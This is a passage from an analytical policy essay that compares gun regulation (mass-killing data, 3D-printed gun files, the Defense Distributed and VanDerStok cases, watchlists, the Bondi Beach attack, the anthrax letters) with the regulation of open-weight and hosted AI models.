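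| Fire | Daegu underground train, South Korea, 2003 | 192 |
| Fire | Kyoto Animation studio, Japan, 2019 | 36 |
| Vehicle | Nice, France, 2016 | 86 |
| Vehicle | Zhuhai, China, 2024 | 35 |
| Vehicle | New Orleans, United States, 2025 | 14 |
| Knife | Sagamihara care home, Japan, 2016 | 19 |
| Knife | Bondi Junction shopping centre, Australia, 2024 | 6 |
| Gun | Las Vegas, United States, 2017 | 60 |
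| Gun | Christchurch, New Zealand, 2019 | 51 |

A person without a gun can evidently kill dozens of people with fire or a lorry, but these weapons depend more on the setting than guns do. A fire kills many people only if they cannot get out, and cities can protect crowds from lorries with barriers. A knife attacker has to reach each victim, and 19 deaths is exceptional. On 14 December 2012, a man with a knife wounded more than 20 children at a school in Chenpeng, China, and all of them survived. The same day, a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Two attacks prove little by themselves, but they illustrate how an attacker who substitutes another weapon for a gun may kill far fewer people.

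The Australian totals show no sign that killers switched to other weapons on a large scale, which should have raised deaths by other means after 1996. Chapman and colleagues found that those deaths fell, though whatever reduced them could have hidden some switching. Australia has had mass killings without guns since the agreement, such as an arson attack on a backpackers' hostel in Childers that killed 15 people in 2000. But it had deadly arson attacks before 1996 too, and nothing suggests that the Childers arsonist would otherwise have used a rifle.

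Canada's record offers less support for gun control. *Mass homicide by firearm in Canada* examined killings from 1974 to 2020 and found no clear drop in mass shootings, relative to mass killings by other means, after the country introduced licensing, waiting periods and weapon bans. Shootings became more common relative to other methods after rules were tightened in the 1980s, the opposite of what would happen if killers had switched from guns to other methods. Mass killings declined gradually over the whole period. Small numbers make the effects of laws even harder to judge in Canada than in the United States, because Canada has far fewer people.

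Suicide provides the clearest evidence of people switching from guns to other methods. *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada* (Langmann, 2020) found that gun suicides among men aged 45 to 59 fell after the laws of 1991 and 1994, but hangings rose and the overall suicide rate hardly changed. *Method-Specific Suicide Mortality Trends in Australian Men from 1978 to 2017* reports that gun suicides among men in New South Wales also fell over that period while hangings rose, relative to poisonings. Some of this may be a change of habit unrelated to gun laws. Even so, a fall in gun deaths can overstate the number of lives saved, so studies need to count deaths by every method.

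### What friction can achieve

RAND found that waiting periods probably reduce homicides. Anyone prepared to wait can still buy a gun, so the finding suggests that some people who would have killed this week no longer want to next week. Most murders are not mass shootings, and many start with a quarrel or a bad night, so a delay of a few days can prevent some of them.

Mass killers are a harder case because many plan their attacks, but even someone who plans for months may not be able to get the weapon he wants. NRA-ILA quotes a professor who wrote in 2012 that mass killers plan methodically, "finding the means no matter what laws or other impediments" stand in their way. But a man with no criminal contacts may be able to buy a rifle in a shop and have no idea how to buy one illegally. If he settles for a slower gun or a smaller magazine, he may still attack but kill fewer people. The limited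 evidence for permits and magazine bans fits this account but is too weak to prove it.

A gun law should be judged by rates over many years. Neither the killings at Osmington nor the quiet years before them are enough to show whether the 1996 agreement worked. Long-run rates suit guns because each attack does limited harm, whereas a single attack in the tail-risk model could outweigh all the lives saved before it.

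A waiting period for gun purchases works on people whose anger fades within days, but nobody makes a pathogen in that time. Longer obstacles would still discourage many would-be biological attackers, and Righetti assumes that half of them give up each time the effort doubles. Those who remained would be the most patient, the group for which the gun evidence is weakest.

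## Home-made guns and the comparison between guns and AI

Checks on gun buyers work because most guns are made in a factory and sold through a shop, but home-made guns bypass both steps. Some are built from kits of nearly finished parts, and others from digital files that a 3D printer can use to make plastic parts. A company has to manufacture each kit and post it to a customer, whereas the files spread like any other software. This makes the files the closest parallel in firearms policy to an AI model that anyone can download.

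### The fight over publishing gun files

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, published files for printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department told the company to take them down under arms-export rules like those officials once applied to encryption software. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies stayed online. Defense Distributed sued, but the lower courts would not let it publish the files during the case. Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* lists the company's petition to the Supreme Court as denied. In 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to allow publication.

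*Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (Flores, 2026), a filing on the company's behalf, reproduces a federal appeal court's account of its dispute with New Jersey. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened legal action unless the company stopped publishing the files for New Jersey residents. The company took the files off its website and posted them to customers on USB drives instead. That November New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state except licensed manufacturers digital instructions that can program a printer to make a gun or a gun part. The company has published the files online again since 2020, but it screens visitors and refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence, as well as anyone outside the United States. It therefore restricts access itself while fighting the state's restrictions, though it can screen only the people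 who come to its own website.

In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's lawsuit. The company had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers all computer code. It relied partly on *Junger v. Daley*, a 2000 decision in which the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score because specialists use both to communicate, even though most people can't read either. Judge Cheryl Krause replied that code, unlike a score, can be used purely to carry out a task, without expressing anything. She borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who had pointed out that nobody has a right to rob a bank, even though doing so would be a very effective way to teach bank robbery.

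Krause held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code and that courts must look at the facts of each case. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law-journal article, lists five factors in her test: the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates. The court did not apply the test to gun files because Defense Distributed had not explained what its various files did and had turned down a chance to add the details.

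Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, asked the Supreme Court in August to take the case. According to Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, a report for a gun-rights website, they asked whether the suit belongs in Texas or New Jersey, and whether the First Amendment covers code as such or only code with some further sign of expression. Edwards thinks the Texas courts might side with the company because of *Junger*, but that decision does not bind them, since Texas is in the Fifth Circuit. The Supreme Court asked New Jersey for a response, which requires the interest of only one justice. The state filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), lists no decision.

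Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find the code. Open-weight AI models would be a hard case. A model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read, and most people who download them want a working tool, which suggests that the parameters are functional code. But researchers also publish parameters so that others can study them. Under Krause's test, the same file might be speech in one setting and a product in another, so a government that restricted open-weight models could not be sure that courts would uphold the restriction.

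### Kits and *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Kits are easier to regulate because someone has to sell them. In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which enforces federal gun law, issued a rule on untraceable home-made guns, often called "ghost guns". The rule treats a kit as a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into one. According to the Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, sellers of such kits need a federal licence and must add serial numbers, check buyers' backgrounds and record their sales.

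The Supreme Court upheld the rule in March 2025 by seven votes to two. Justice Neil Gorsuch concluded for the majority that the Gun Control Act of 1968 covers at least some kits (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok*, 2025). The challengers, who included a kit producer and a retailer, had argued that the Act gave ATF no power to redefine hobbyists' kits as firearms (Roll Call, *Supreme Court upholds federal regulation of ‘ghost guns’*, 2025). Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with them in his dissent, writing that the kits "do not meet the statutory definition" and that this should have ended the case (Washington Examiner, *Supreme Court upholds Biden-era ATF rule for ‘ghost guns’*).

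The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court needed to find only that ATF could lawfully apply it to some products. Kits that take more expertise or special tools to finish may still fall outside it. President Trump ordered a review of his predecessor's gun regulations in February 2025, but the rule remains in place, and AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers have learned that no replacement is coming. ATF has proposed smaller changes. It is considering requiring dealers to keep their sales records for only 20 or 30 years instead of indefinitely, according to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*.

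### What police recoveries show

Gorsuch cited a rise in ghost guns linked to crime, from 1,600 in 2017 to more than 19,000 in 2021. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives a fuller count of 27,490 in 2023 and 92,702 from 2017 to 2023. The agency links these guns to about 1,692 homicide-related offences. Everytown calculates that home-made guns were 4 per cent of the crime guns that police recovered and traced in that period.

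The count is a poor measure of how many home-made guns exist. ATF thinks it rose partly because police officers have become better at recognising these guns, and that police forces hold many more that they never submitted for tracing. *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms*, an ATF report, warns that traced guns are not a random sample, that police forces have different policies on tracing, and that some traced guns were never used in a crime.

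The total also includes items that are not guns. About three-quarters of the items were pistols or rifles, and roughly 12 per cent were machine guns, machine-gun parts or conversion devices, which make an ordinary gun fire automatically. North Dakota, which has fewer than 800,000 people, accounted for 980 of the conversion devices recovered from 2019 to 2023, almost as many as Texas. A few large seizures or an unusual reporting practice could explain North Dakota's count, and either could distort the national trend.

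Police recoveries of home-made guns rose by only 1 per cent in 2023, the first full year of the kit rule, after rising 41 per cent the year before. The rule may have helped, but police often recover a gun years after someone made it, and one flat year is not enough evidence to tell.

### Attacks with home-made weapons

On 9 October 2019 a far-right gunman tried to enter a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were observing Yom Kippur. He had made most of his weapons himself, some with printed parts, and had written that he wanted to show that improvised guns worked. A locked door kept him out. He fired at people nearby and killed two, but his guns jammed repeatedly. In July 2022 a man in Nara, Japan, fired a home-made gun at the former prime minister Shinzo Abe from a few metres away during a campaign speech. The first shot missed, and the second killed Abe.

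People survived the Halle attack because the attacker's home-made guns stopped working, but Abe's killer only needed his to work once, at close range. Japan has since made it a crime to encourage illegal gun ownership, for example by posting instructions online. Like the American law on bomb-making instructions, this law punishes people who spread the information but cannot remove the copies already in circulation.

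Guns assembled from kits or factory-made parts are closer to ordinary guns, and people have committed mass killings with them. In California, gunmen in Santa Monica in 2013 and Rancho Tehama in 2017 each killed five people using rifles they had assembled themselves. Officials had turned down one of the men when he tried to buy a gun, and a court order barred the other from having any. ATF also lists a 2018 workplace shooting in Middleton, Wisconsin, in which the gunman used a pistol made from a kit.

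Most mass killers have nevertheless used factory-made guns. In the United States, the simplest explanation is that most of them could legally buy a reliable gun, so they had little to gain by printing a worse one. Home-made guns matter most to people whom a shop would turn away. In countries with strict gun laws, far more people are in that position, but they also have trouble getting ammunition and must build and test a weapon in secret.

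Home-made guns may also be rare in massacres because they are rare overall. If 4 per cent of mass shootings involved one, matching their share of traced guns, there would be a 44 per cent chance that none of the next 20 did. Several years without such an attack would therefore be weak evidence about whether the designs are dangerous. The quality of printed guns could also improve, and ATF reports that police are finding more of them.

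There is less reason for comfort with AI than with home-made guns. Printed guns have been poor substitutes for factory rifles, so refusing to sell someone a rifle still makes a difference. Open-weight models are much closer substitutes for the best commercial models, which they trail by months on most measures. A customer turned away by an AI company may just switch to a slightly older model with no safeguards.

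### The case for wide ownership

Some gun-rights supporters believe that AI should spread. Dean's essay *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, which the website ZeroHedge reposted from the conservative magazine American Thinker in September 2023, objects to comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Dean thinks safety from nuclear weapons depends on keeping them in the hands of a few rational actors, because both sides lose in a nuclear exchange. He thinks the opposite is true of guns, because the best answer to a mass shooter is another person with a gun. He expects tyranny if only the state has guns, and plunder if a ban disarms everyone except criminals.

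Dean then applies this to intelligence. Defendants have a right to a lawyer because an untrained person would be at a great disadvantage against a prosecutor. In the same way, a person with an AI model could stand up to a company or an official that also has one. He therefore wants more public access to open models and no regulation, because he expects regulation would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies.

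The argument that wide access helps people defend themselves is stronger for legal disputes than for mass shootings. In a contract dispute or an argument with an insurer, both sides are doing the same kind of work, so a model that helps one can help the other. In a mass shooting, the victims are often dead before anybody can shoot back. RAND's finding that homicides rise under laws that make concealed-carry permits easier to get also counts against the idea that wider gun-carrying makes people safer overall. The argument fails altogether when the attacker's weapon is a disease, since a neighbour with an equally good model cannot stop an infection that has already spread.

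Even if AI is unlike a nuclear weapon, it does not follow that it is like a gun. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, also think the nuclear comparison fails, because so many firms and countries develop AI and no clear line separates peaceful from harmful systems, but they draw a different conclusion from Dean. They want governments to agree on limits to their own use of AI, as they have for conduct at sea and in space, and to make companies assess the risks of advanced models before release. They also mention a list of 55 analogies for AI compiled by researchers at Cambridge, which is a good reason not to rely on any single one.

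Boyle (2025) argues more broadly in *The Right to Bear Technology* that Americans believe they have a right to use technology in general, as a form of expression, leverage "and if necessary, force", and that this belief explains why American technology companies dominate the world. She works for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which republished the essay from The Free Press. She points out that the Second Amendment, which protects the right to keep and bear arms, is the only amendment that gives Americans a right to a specific piece of technology. She does not mention AI by name, but her argument would cover it.

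The firm has a stake in this dispute because it invests in AI companies, which stand to earn more if governments restrict their products less. It has also helped fund a political campaign against strict AI rules. That does not make Boyle wrong, but her evidence does not show that America prospered because private citizens could own dangerous technology. She notes that the Department of Defense bought 72 percent of all integrated circuits in 1965 and that the Polaris missile drove demand for computing. Both are examples of a government buying technology for its own forces.

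*AI is the frontier of the Second Amendment*, a 2026 newsletter from Open Source Defense, applies the idea directly to AI. The group supports gun rights and also invests in start-ups, so it too has a financial interest. It accepts that AI is dangerous but argues that the internet was too, that governments left it largely unregulated, and that the benefits have been worth tens of trillions of dollars or more. It thinks the Second Amendment suits AI better than the First, because the Second rests on the idea that dangerous technology should be in many hands and that the good uses will counter the bad ones. It accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of giving up this freedom by letting the government interfere with their models.

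The internet's record is good evidence about frequent, limited harms, because decades of use have shown roughly how much damage they do. It is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, since a technology can produce large benefits for many years before it causes one. A reader of the newsletter thought encryption had escaped restriction less because of legal arguments than because nobody could stop it, and that open-weight models might do so for the same reason. That forecast may be accurate, but it is no reason to welcome the result.

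The Second Amendment would also protect AI users less than its supporters hope. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court recognised an individual right to own a gun for self-defence. It added that the ruling cast no doubt on long-standing bans on gun possession by felons or on conditions for the commercial sale of arms, and it acknowledged a tradition of prohibiting "dangerous and unusual weapons". Even if courts treated AI models exactly like guns, governments could still require companies to check their customers.

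### The case for friction

Miessler (2026), in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?*, uses guns to argue for restrictions on AI models. He writes that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery stores do not put them in the convenience aisle because people sometimes have destructive impulses, and a delay gives those impulses time to pass. He thinks the AI models used by billions of people should refuse to help with suicide, murder or terrorism, and should start a conversation about what is wrong. He accepts that other models will help anyway, but thinks they should not be the norm.

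Miessler disagrees with Dean even though he wants everyone to have open models at least as good as the closed ones, and agrees that some rich people and governments would like to keep the best AI for themselves. They disagree partly because Dean is thinking of an ordinary person facing a powerful institution, while Miessler is thinking of the same person in a crisis, when they might do harm.

The research on waiting periods supports Miessler on suicide and on murders committed in anger. It supports him less on terrorism, which takes planning. AI also provides less friction than a gun shop. A waiting period lasts for days, but someone refused by one chatbot may be able to find another that will comply the same evening. The refusal still helps if the person gives up or accepts the offer to talk. It can also help stop a planned attack if the company notices a series of refused requests and looks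 into them.

### Guns, pathogens and AI models compared

Both sides choose the features of guns that support their argument. The table also includes pathogens because the most serious worry about AI is that it could help someone make a pathogen.

| | Guns | Pathogens | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of copying | Materials and labour for every gun, though design files are free to copy | Low for someone who has a live sample and can grow it | Almost nothing for a downloaded model, though running it takes computing power |
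| Visibility of possession | Moderate, with sales records and registers in many places | Low, though laboratories and suppliers leave traces | Very low on a private computer, high on a company's own service |
| Maximum harm per use | Dozens of deaths | Millions or more, if contagious | Depends on what the model helps someone do |
| Need for skill | Low | High | Low to ask for help, often high to act on it |
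| Defensive value | Some for the owner, disputed for society | Almost none for a private owner | High in cybersecurity, limited against a pandemic |
| Possibility of recall | Partial, through buybacks and seizures | Possible before release, very hard afterwards | Possible on a company's own service, not after release of an open-weight model |

How easily a capability can be copied determines whether controlling its producers helps. Each factory-made gun costs money to make, so a rule on a few hundred manufacturers affects nearly the whole supply. Pathogens multiply by themselves, but a would-be attacker first has to obtain or make a live sample, so suppliers of biological materials have a role rather like a gun dealer's. An AI developer can control its model only until it releases the parameters, because after that anyone with a copy can supply everyone else.

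Where the authorities can place a check depends partly on whether they can see who has a dangerous thing. Australia can require owners to register their guns, but a home-made gun won't be on any register. A sample of a pathogen may fit in a small tube, so officials are more likely to notice the orders and laboratory work that come before it. A model on a private computer leaves even less to notice. But a company that runs the model for its customers can see every request, so a rule like the gun dealer's background check makes most sense for hosted AI services.

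Whether a rule that some people evade is good enough depends mostly on how much harm each use can do. For an AI model, that harm varies widely because the same model might help one user write a fraudulent email and another plan an epidemic. Partial control is therefore worth having against fraud, most hacking and help with shootings or bombings, as it is with guns, but against help with pandemic pathogens its main benefit is delay.

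Almost anyone can fire a gun, so gun laws concentrate on who can get one. Asking an AI model a question is just as easy, but someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs laboratory skill to act on the answer, as the trial with novices showed. This is the main reason that owning a powerful model is not yet like owning a powerful weapon, although it applies less to hacking.

The case for wide ownership depends on how useful the thing is for defence. A gun can protect its owner, even if researchers dispute whether more guns make a society safer. Nobody is safer because a neighbour keeps a dangerous virus. AI comes closest to Dean's picture in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a model to fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. That is a good reason to give defenders early access, though a hospital with no one to install the fixes would gain little.

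Guns and AI differ most in whether they can be recalled. A government can allow a type of gun and later take it back, as Australia did with its buyback, so it can wait for evidence before restricting it. Released model weights cannot be recalled, so the decision to restrict an open-weight model has to come before its release, when there is less evidence.

The kit rule is a useful precedent for regulating open-weight models. ATF classifies a kit by what a buyer can readily make from it, even though the kit cannot fire as sold. Regulators could likewise judge an open-weight model by testing what it can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The precedent covers only how to classify the product. A kit seller can check each buyer's background, but this is much harder for a website that lets anyone download a file. Defense Distributed's screening shows that even a willing publisher can check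 only people who get the files directly from it.

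## Why watchlists miss attackers

A seller screening buyers for links to terrorism usually checks them against a government watchlist of named suspects. Officials can use a match to refuse access, as the United States does when it keeps people on its no-fly list off aircraft. They can also hold an application for review while someone looks for a legal reason to refuse it, or let it through and quietly alert investigators.

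A government can justify a much longer list for alerts than for refusals, because a mistaken alert wastes an investigator's afternoon, while a mistaken refusal deprives a harmless person of something, perhaps for years.

### People nobody has listed

Officials can list only people they have some reason to suspect, and many attackers give them none. Widening the list adds mostly harmless people, because the base rate (the share of the population that intends an attack) is so low.

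Suppose 100 of a country's 250 million adults intend an attack, and a watchlist includes 90 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. That would be remarkably accurate for a judgement about what people intend. The list would still miss ten attackers, and it would include the other 90 alongside about 2.5 million other people, so roughly one listed person in 28,000 would be an attacker.

A person on such a list is 90 times as likely to be an attacker as an adult picked at random, but the random adult's chance is only one in 2.5 million. If one investigator could look into 100 people a year, checking everyone on the list within a year would take 25,000 investigators.

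Officials can shorten the list by requiring stronger evidence, such as a conviction, a recorded threat or contact with a known group. Some attackers have left no such evidence, so they drop off the list along with the harmless people. The table adds two narrower lists, with invented rates, to illustrate the trade-off.

| List | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | People on the list | Share who are attackers | Attackers missed |
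|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 1% | 2.5 million | 1 in 28,000 | 10 |
| Narrower | 50% | 0.01% | 25,000 | 1 in 500 | 50 |
| Narrowest | 20% | 0.001% | 2,500 | 1 in 126 | 80 |

The United States' watchlist of its own residents is closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. In a 2017 court filing, the government said its terrorist watchlist held about 1.2 million people, of whom only about 4,600 were American citizens or permanent residents. Those 4,600 are about two in every 100,000 US adults, so the list must leave out nearly everyone who has not already attracted an investigation.

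A match becomes more useful when officials combine it with another unusual fact. Suppose half the attackers on the broad list try to buy a particular item in a given year, but only one in 1,000 of the other people on it do. That group would contain 45 attackers and about 2,500 others, or one attacker in every 57 people, and would be small enough to investigate. This works only if harmless people seldom buy the item. Millions of Americans buy guns every year, so a gun purchase would narrow the list much less.

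### Listed people who can still buy

Even a correct listing may have no legal effect. American federal law bars felons, fugitives, unlawful drug users and several other groups from having guns, but it does not bar people merely because the government suspects them of terrorism. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has counted how often people on the watchlist try to buy guns.

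The FBI began checking gun buyers against the terrorist watchlist in February 2004. By February 2010, people on the list had been involved in 1,225 firearm or explosives checks, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist Screening* (2010). The FBI let 1,116 of these transactions (about 91 per cent) go ahead and refused 109. GAO's 2016 update found almost the same share through the end of 2015, with 2,265 of 2,477 allowed.

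These are counts of checks, and one person can account for several. GAO's *Gun Control and Terrorism* (2005) reports that 44 matches in the first five months involved 36 people. The FBI does not know how many approved checks ended in a sale, and the figures do not show how many of the buyers were dangerous. The 91 per cent approval rate mainly reflects what the law forbids. A stricter law could reduce it to zero, but that would not stop an attack if none of those buyers was planning one.

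GAO's *Firearm and Explosives Background Checks Involving Terrorist Watch List Records* (2009) describes what happens when a buyer's background check matches a watchlist record. FBI staff delay the sale and ask the Terrorist Screening Center, which maintains the list, to compare the buyer's name, date of birth and other details with the record. If the record is the buyer's, FBI staff ask counterterrorism agents whether they know of anything that would disqualify the buyer. An agent may know, for example, that the buyer is in the country illegally, which the databases may not yet show. If the dealer isn't told of a disqualifying reason within three business days, the sale may go ahead.

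In 2007, the Justice Department proposed a bill that would let the attorney general block the sale of a weapon to a known or suspected terrorist if he reasonably believed the buyer might use it for terrorism. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced versions of the bill, and the Senate voted down further proposals in 2015 and 2016. None has become federal law, although New Jersey denies gun permits to people on the federal watchlist.

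The 2016 votes followed an attack in Orlando, Florida, that killed 49 people. The FBI had put the gunman on the watchlist while it investigated him in 2013 and 2014, and removed him after closing the case. He then bought his guns legally. A ban on sales to people currently on the list would not have stopped him, and a ban that also covered people previously on it would apply to many whom investigators had cleared.

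### The dispute over due process

Officials can add someone to the American watchlist on "reasonable suspicion" of links to terrorism, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the evidence is often secret. Because the Supreme Court has recognised an individual right to own a gun, critics object that blocking gun sales to people on the list would take away a constitutional right from people who have not been convicted of a crime and may not know what they are accused of. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon accepted a similar objection about air travel, ruling that the procedure for challenging a place on the no-fly list was unconstitutional because the government did not tell travellers whether they were on it or why.

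The Justice Department's draft let buyers challenge a refusal, but it protected the secret information behind the listing, which would have made a challenge hard to win. GAO wanted Congress to require written guidelines on when the attorney general could refuse, like the existing criteria for the no-fly list. The department would not commit to writing any, but a later bill included the requirement.

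Giving notice would meet part of the objection but make police work harder. The Congressional Research Service asked whether the proposal would make terrorists more aware of how the government screens people. A member of a terrorist group could try to buy a rifle just to find out whether the FBI had noticed him.

Supporters of the existing system can reply that a match is useful even when the sale goes ahead. In 2005 the FBI told its field offices how to obtain a listed buyer's address and the make, model and serial number of the gun, and let them share this information with other agencies. In October 2008 its counterterrorism staff analysed attempted purchases for the first time, looking for people who might threaten the coming presidential inauguration. They found the analysis useful enough to repeat, and by 2010 the FBI was preparing monthly reports.

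The evidence for this reply comes mostly from the FBI's own officials, and GAO's accounts don't include a count of attacks that the information helped prevent. Even so, a quiet alert seems a sensible response to weak suspicion about a gun buyer, because it barely burdens a harmless person and investigators may learn from it that someone they already suspect is now armed. An alert can't stop an attack that happens before anyone acts on it, so it is better suited to a weapon that might kill dozens than to one that might kill millions.

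Under a 2002 act on bioterrorism, the US government can already limit or deny access to the most dangerous germs and toxins if a federal agency reasonably suspects the applicant of involvement in terrorism, but the same level of suspicion does not block a rifle sale. Very few people need these germs for their work, so refusing access affects far fewer people than refusing gun sales would, and there is no constitutional right to own them.

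### Mistaken matches

A check can also fail because it compares records instead of people. Two people may share a name and a birthday, and one person's name may have several spellings. In 2011 the Russian security service warned the FBI and the CIA about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, who bombed the Boston Marathon with his brother in April 2013, killing three people. American officials had reportedly put him on more than one list, but he travelled to Russia for six months in 2012 without fully alerting them. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press accounts, suggests that the lists or the airline's records may have contained a different spelling of his name, possibly because of how it was transliterated from Cyrillic.

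A correct match might not have prevented the bombing. The FBI had already assessed Tsarnaev and apparently closed the assessment in June 2011. Critics argue that news of the trip might have made agents look at him again, which is plausible but impossible to test.

Software that accepts looser matches can catch more variant spellings, but it will also confuse more innocent people with someone on the list. Human errors can also harm innocent people. In 2004 an FBI agent misread a form, ticked the wrong boxes and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a doctoral student at Stanford, on the no-fly list. It took her until 2014 to get a court to order the government to correct its records.

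### The Bondi Beach attack

Even when officials have identified the right person, that person may be able to use a relative's weapons. On 14 December 2025, two gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police shot dead one suspect, Sajid Akram. Prosecutors charged his son Naveed with a terrorist act, 15 murders and 40 attempted murders. He had not entered pleas by April 2026, when the Irish Times published *Inquiry into Bondi Beach attack and anti-Semitism recommends gun reforms* (2026). The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary hearing that the pair had allegedly acted alone and been inspired by Islamic State (AFP (2026)).

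The father had a recreational hunting licence and belonged to a gun club. The two men had six registered guns, and the licence had no incidents on record, according to The Independent's *Bondi gunman had ‘no incidents’ with his firearms licence*. To get the licence, he had to pass a background check and satisfy New South Wales authorities that he was a "fit and proper person". He apparently met every requirement, even under the national licensing standards that the states agreed to in 1996.

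The Jewish Chronicle reported that the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic security agency, examined the son for six months in 2019, judged that he posed no "ongoing threat" and did not put him on a watchlist. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, explained in a *TV interview* (Department of Home Affairs transcript, 2025) that ASIO had been working through the associates of people it was already watching.

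ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, defended that decision in the agency's *Senate Estimates opening statement February 2026* (2026). After an outside reviewer had examined its records, ASIO stood by its view that neither man was a violent extremist in 2019. Burgess said ASIO did not know the attackers were planning anything, and that they appeared to have hidden their plot carefully. ASIO has also rejected claims by an Australian television programme that it missed early warning signs (Mediaweek's *ASIO issues rare warning to ABC ahead of Four Corners Bondi investigation*).

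Later accounts cast doubt on the claim that the son was on no list. According to WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the inquiry, ASIO disclosed in a written submission that he had been on a security threat list in 2022. HeadTopics' *ASIO Admits to Failing to Stop Bondi Gunman*, an unreliable news summary, describes him as a "residual risk" that year. If these accounts are right, he was another listed person whose listing did not affect access to guns. Neither explains what officials were supposed to do about someone in that category.

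Information did not pass easily between ASIO and the state's gun registry. Burgess said ASIO had never received a referral from a firearms licensing authority, according to a submission quoted in SSAA's *Chris Minns*, an article from a shooters' association with an interest in the dispute. The registry also lacked intelligence staff, which its commander had acknowledged was a significant risk to public safety. Officials approved an intelligence post in late 2023 but did not fill it until early 2025, according to The Queenslander's *Risky gaps in guns registry noted years before Bondi*.

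Better communication might not have been enough. If the registry had asked about the father, ASIO would presumably have reported its 2019 conclusion that neither man was a violent extremist. A licensing officer would then have had little reason to refuse him a licence, unless the rules treated the investigation itself as grounds for refusal.

New South Wales has since adopted such a rule. It denies a firearms permit to anyone the authorities have investigated for terrorism-related activity, and to anyone who associates or lives with such a person. On 20 January 2026 the federal parliament passed a law that lets states use federal intelligence in licensing decisions (Australian Government (2026)). The federal government proposed further limits, including a ban on licences for non-citizens, which would have excluded the father, a permanent resident.

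The New South Wales rule deals directly with access through a relative, but it also applies to people whom investigators have cleared, and to their families. If each person investigated lives with two other adults, the rule covers three times as many people as were investigated, not counting friends. Australians have no constitutional right to a gun, so the legal objection is weaker than in the United States, but most of the people refused will still be harmless. The citizenship rule is cruder, since citizenship is a poor guide to whether someone plans an attack.

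A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, published an interim report on the attack on 30 April 2026. The commission found that existing laws had not hindered the security agencies in preventing or responding to it, according to The Straits Times' *Initial Australian inquiry into Bondi Beach shooting calls for counter-terrorism reforms*. This is hard to reconcile with the need for a new law in January to give licensing officials access to federal intelligence, unless the commission meant only the agencies' own powers. Its 14 recommendations include a review of how joint counterterrorism teams share information and faster work on national gun laws. Five are confidential, according to the Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion's *Interim Report* (2026) page.

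The commission has not yet said whether the agencies made mistakes. It said it could not reach a conclusion from the agencies' documents alone (Open Forum, *More questions than answers*), and its final report is due on 14 December 2026 (LSJ, 2026). Some politicians want to repeal gun restrictions passed after the attack. Leon Elski, a survivor, gave evidence in support of the laws at a hearing in November (The Queenslander, *‘Something has failed’*, 2026).

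Security investigations did not prevent this attack, but Burgess told the Senate that ASIO and the police had disrupted 28 major terrorist plots since September 2014. In August 2024 he had predicted that the most likely attack would come from an individual or small group, using easily obtained weapons such as guns, with little or no warning. The forecast was accurate, but nobody could have used it to work out which licence holders to check.

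### The anthrax letters

A watchlist protects least against people an institution has already vetted and trusted. In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, since 1980. He was an expert on anthrax vaccines and had helped the FBI examine material from the attack.

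Ivins killed himself in July 2008, as prosecutors were preparing to charge him. His lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, relying on genetic tests as well as circumstantial evidence, such as the hours he had spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the letters were mailed. Some spores in the letters had unusual mutations. Investigators looked for four of these mutations in samples from laboratories that held the same strain, Ames, and traced the samples that contained all four to a flask in Ivins's care.

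Scientific reviewers later found that the department had overstated the genetic evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain and that the spores were consistent with having come from the flask. But the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 GAO criticised the FBI for not validating its genetic tests thoroughly or measuring the uncertainty in the results. Neither review considered whether Ivins was guilty, and the FBI has always said that its case did not rest on genetics alone.

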